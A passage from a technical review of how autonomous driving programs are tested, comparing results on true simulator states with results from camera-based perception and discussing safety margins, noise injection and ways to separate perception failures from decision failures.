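PDM-Closed, the better planner, collided roughly twice as often when given detected objects instead of true ones, even after adaptation. A test on true objects would have missed about half of its collisions or more. Diffusion Planner collided so often even when given true objects that the detector made little difference, so better sensors would not fix its collisions. PDM-Closed left the road in 2.5% of drives when given true objects and in 2.2 to 3.5% when given detected ones. The detectors supplied only the objects, so this test could not show the effect of misjudged lane lines.

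In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained driving programs in CARLA on the simulator's exact overhead map of the scene, then replaced that map with one computed from a single front camera. Their main program successfully completed 57% of test routes with the exact map. When they changed only the map, the success rate fell to 20%. With further training on the camera-derived map and a new control interface suited to real vehicles, it rose to 27%.

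The complete system succeeded in 8 of 30 runs. Of the other 22, 9 ended in a collision and 13 ended when the car ran a red light. Two other programs with different training rewards failed in the same two ways. Huang and colleagues attribute these failures to the camera-derived map, which is plausible because its traffic-light layer overlapped the true one by less than 1%.

Their intermediate test suggests that perception was only part of the problem. With the exact map and the new control interface, the main program succeeded on 37% of routes and collided on 30%, so a third of the routes already ended in some other failure. The drop from 37% to 27% is only three runs out of 30, too few to measure the camera's effect precisely.

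### Between seeing and acting

A driving model can fail even when it perceives an obstacle and the car can brake in time. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5, a model that takes camera images, writes out its reasoning and then produces a path. They inserted a stopped vehicle 40 m ahead in 24 reconstructed scenes. The share of runs with a front collision rose by 54 percentage points, from about one in four to four in five. Based on the true positions, the car could have stopped by braking at only 0.35 to 1.4 m/s² from 8 to 24 m away.

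To find the fault, the researchers first checked whether the model's internal image data contained the obstacle. A simple classifier using those data separated scenes with an obstacle from otherwise identical scenes without one almost perfectly (area under the ROC curve 0.998). They then gave the path generator the obstacle's exact position and size and guided it towards stopping in time, without retraining the model. In 24 other scenes, where a lead vehicle stopped and the car had to brake, collisions fell from 13 to none.

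The information was therefore available and the generator could produce a safe stop, but the model did not use the information to produce one. Its planned distance depended much more on the car's recent speed than on the camera images. The classifier result alone would be weak evidence, because the model does not necessarily use information that a researcher can extract from it. The second experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the model's behaviour.

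Such a fault could go unnoticed in recorded driving, because human drivers seldom get into a position that requires late braking for a stopped car. Once a test creates that situation, a collision count from true states reveals the failure, but it does not show whether the system failed to detect the obstacle or detected it and did not respond.

### Repairing perception with an unsafe set

State-based definitions can also guide the repair of a sensor-driven system. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) tested lane keeping and adaptive cruise control in CARLA with three steering methods, three road shapes and six kinds of weather. They defined a state as unsafe if the car's centre had reached the lane line or the car had hit the vehicle ahead. All 54 combinations were safe when the system used true states, but only 9 were safe when it used camera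 estimates, all of them in clear weather.

Their correction has two steps. A neural network, trained on about 5,000 pairs of camera estimates and true states, takes a new estimate and outputs a set of states that could have produced it. A risk function picks the state in that set closest to the unsafe set, and the controller acts as if that state were true. If the camera estimate of the gap is 25 m but the set includes gaps as short as 20 m, the controller acts as if the gap were 20 m.

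The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe combinations safe and lengthened those drives by only 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the set of possible states did not always include the true one. Nine of the 12 used the same steering method, and none used the method based on simple geometry. All three methods passed every test with true states, so those tests did not show how differently the methods would tolerate errors.

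Defining the unsafe set by the car's centre also limits the repair. When the example car's centre reaches the lane line at its present angle, its front corner is already about a metre into the next lane. A correction based on the car's footprint would start earlier.

### The case for testing decisions alone

Better cameras are unlikely to fix a driving program that causes crashes even when given the true state of the road, and a theoretical model also suggests that decisions need separate attention. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probability of an accident during 9,100 hours of driving. When perception overlooked one hazard in a thousand and decisions were otherwise perfect, the probability of a serious accident was about 0.1%. When perception was perfect and decisions failed at a rate of 10⁻⁵, it was 1.2%. But both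 failure rates were assumed, and they are hard to compare because the first is a probability per hazard and the second is a rate over time. The first calculation also assumed that the car always noticed an overlooked hazard after a short delay.

The main objection is that a program trained or judged on perfect states can learn margins that are too thin for noisy ones. A car that always passes 10 cm from its neighbour never collides if every position is exact, but a sensor error of 0.3 m can make it hit the neighbour. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, found evidence of this in CARLA, where a rule-based program that reads the true state is often used to train a program that drives from sensors.

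The revised teacher ignored objects the student's cameras could not see, drove more slowly in darkness and heavy rain, and braked for nearby hazards even without an exact prediction of a collision. At junctions, it also treated oncoming vehicles as larger than they were. On a set of long routes, the student's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100. The original and revised teachers both scored 73 on those routes, so a test on true states would have shown no difference between them.

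The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from wider margins, because Nguyen and colleagues also changed what the teacher could see. On a set of short routes, the student gained only about one point.

### Allowing for sensor errors

One reply to the objection is to add noise to the states. *NavRL++* (2026), a method for robot navigation, trains first in a clean simulation, then with random errors in the input states and randomly removed obstacles. In *REINS* (2026), a system for planning a car's path, random errors of 10% of each variable's standard deviation raised the collision rate on a simulated highway from 5.7 to 8.1%, and that of the strongest competing method from 12.8 to 19.9%. The thresholds in REINS include a margin derived from data, which may explain its smaller increase, but REINS also simulates each action several steps ahead before taking it.

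Random noise is easier to handle than a consistent bias. Independent errors of 1 m average out to about 0.3 m over ten records, but if fog makes every gap appear 1 m too long, averaging does not reduce the error. The REINS tests also leave out hidden vehicles, map errors and cases in which the tracker confuses two vehicles. A more realistic test would draw its errors from recorded differences between camera estimates and true states, using pairs like those Miao and colleagues collected.

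A second reply is to widen the thresholds by the expected error. With errors of 1 m in the gap and 1 m/s in the closing speed, catching every true time to collision below 1.5 s requires a threshold of 16/9, or about 1.8 s, at a closing speed of 10 m/s, and about 2.8 s at 3 m/s. A single wider threshold either misses slow approaches or raises extra alarms in fast ones. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) derives a bound on the lasting error that imperfect perception causes in a controlled car, and tests its results on adaptive cruise control. Such a bound could help set the margin.

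In a test on true states, the wider margin holds the program to a stricter requirement. With 0.3 m added to the lane condition, the example car just passes with 0.32 m of clearance, while a car with 0.1 m fails even though it is inside its lane. The requirement is hardest to meet where space is short. A truck 2.5 m wide, centred in a 3.5 m lane, has 0.5 m on each side and could move only 0.2 m either way before failing.

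The third reply is to let the program drive from sensors and score it with the simulator's true state. In CARLA's public benchmarks, the program receives camera images or lidar data, and the simulator counts collisions and red-light violations from exact positions. The predicates in the earlier sections need no changes, because they depend only on what the car did. Nguyen and colleagues' best student scored 62 on the long routes, against 73 for the teacher. They attribute much of the gap to the limits of learning by imitation, so it does not measure perception alone.

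Scores from a sensor-driven run mix errors in perception with errors in decisions. Running the same scenes again with the true objects separates the two, as in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues. This works only for a program that accepts a list of objects. A model that plans a path directly from images requires an intervention like the one by Cercola and colleagues.

A classifier fitted to simulated images may also fail on real ones. Cercola and colleagues fitted an obstacle classifier to CARLA images, and it stopped working when they applied it to scenes reconstructed from real recordings. On a real road, there is no exact state to score against. Zhu and colleagues built their state data from lidar tracks and a map. Because the human driver's trip had been free of incidents, they treated every violation by that driver as a probable error in the data.
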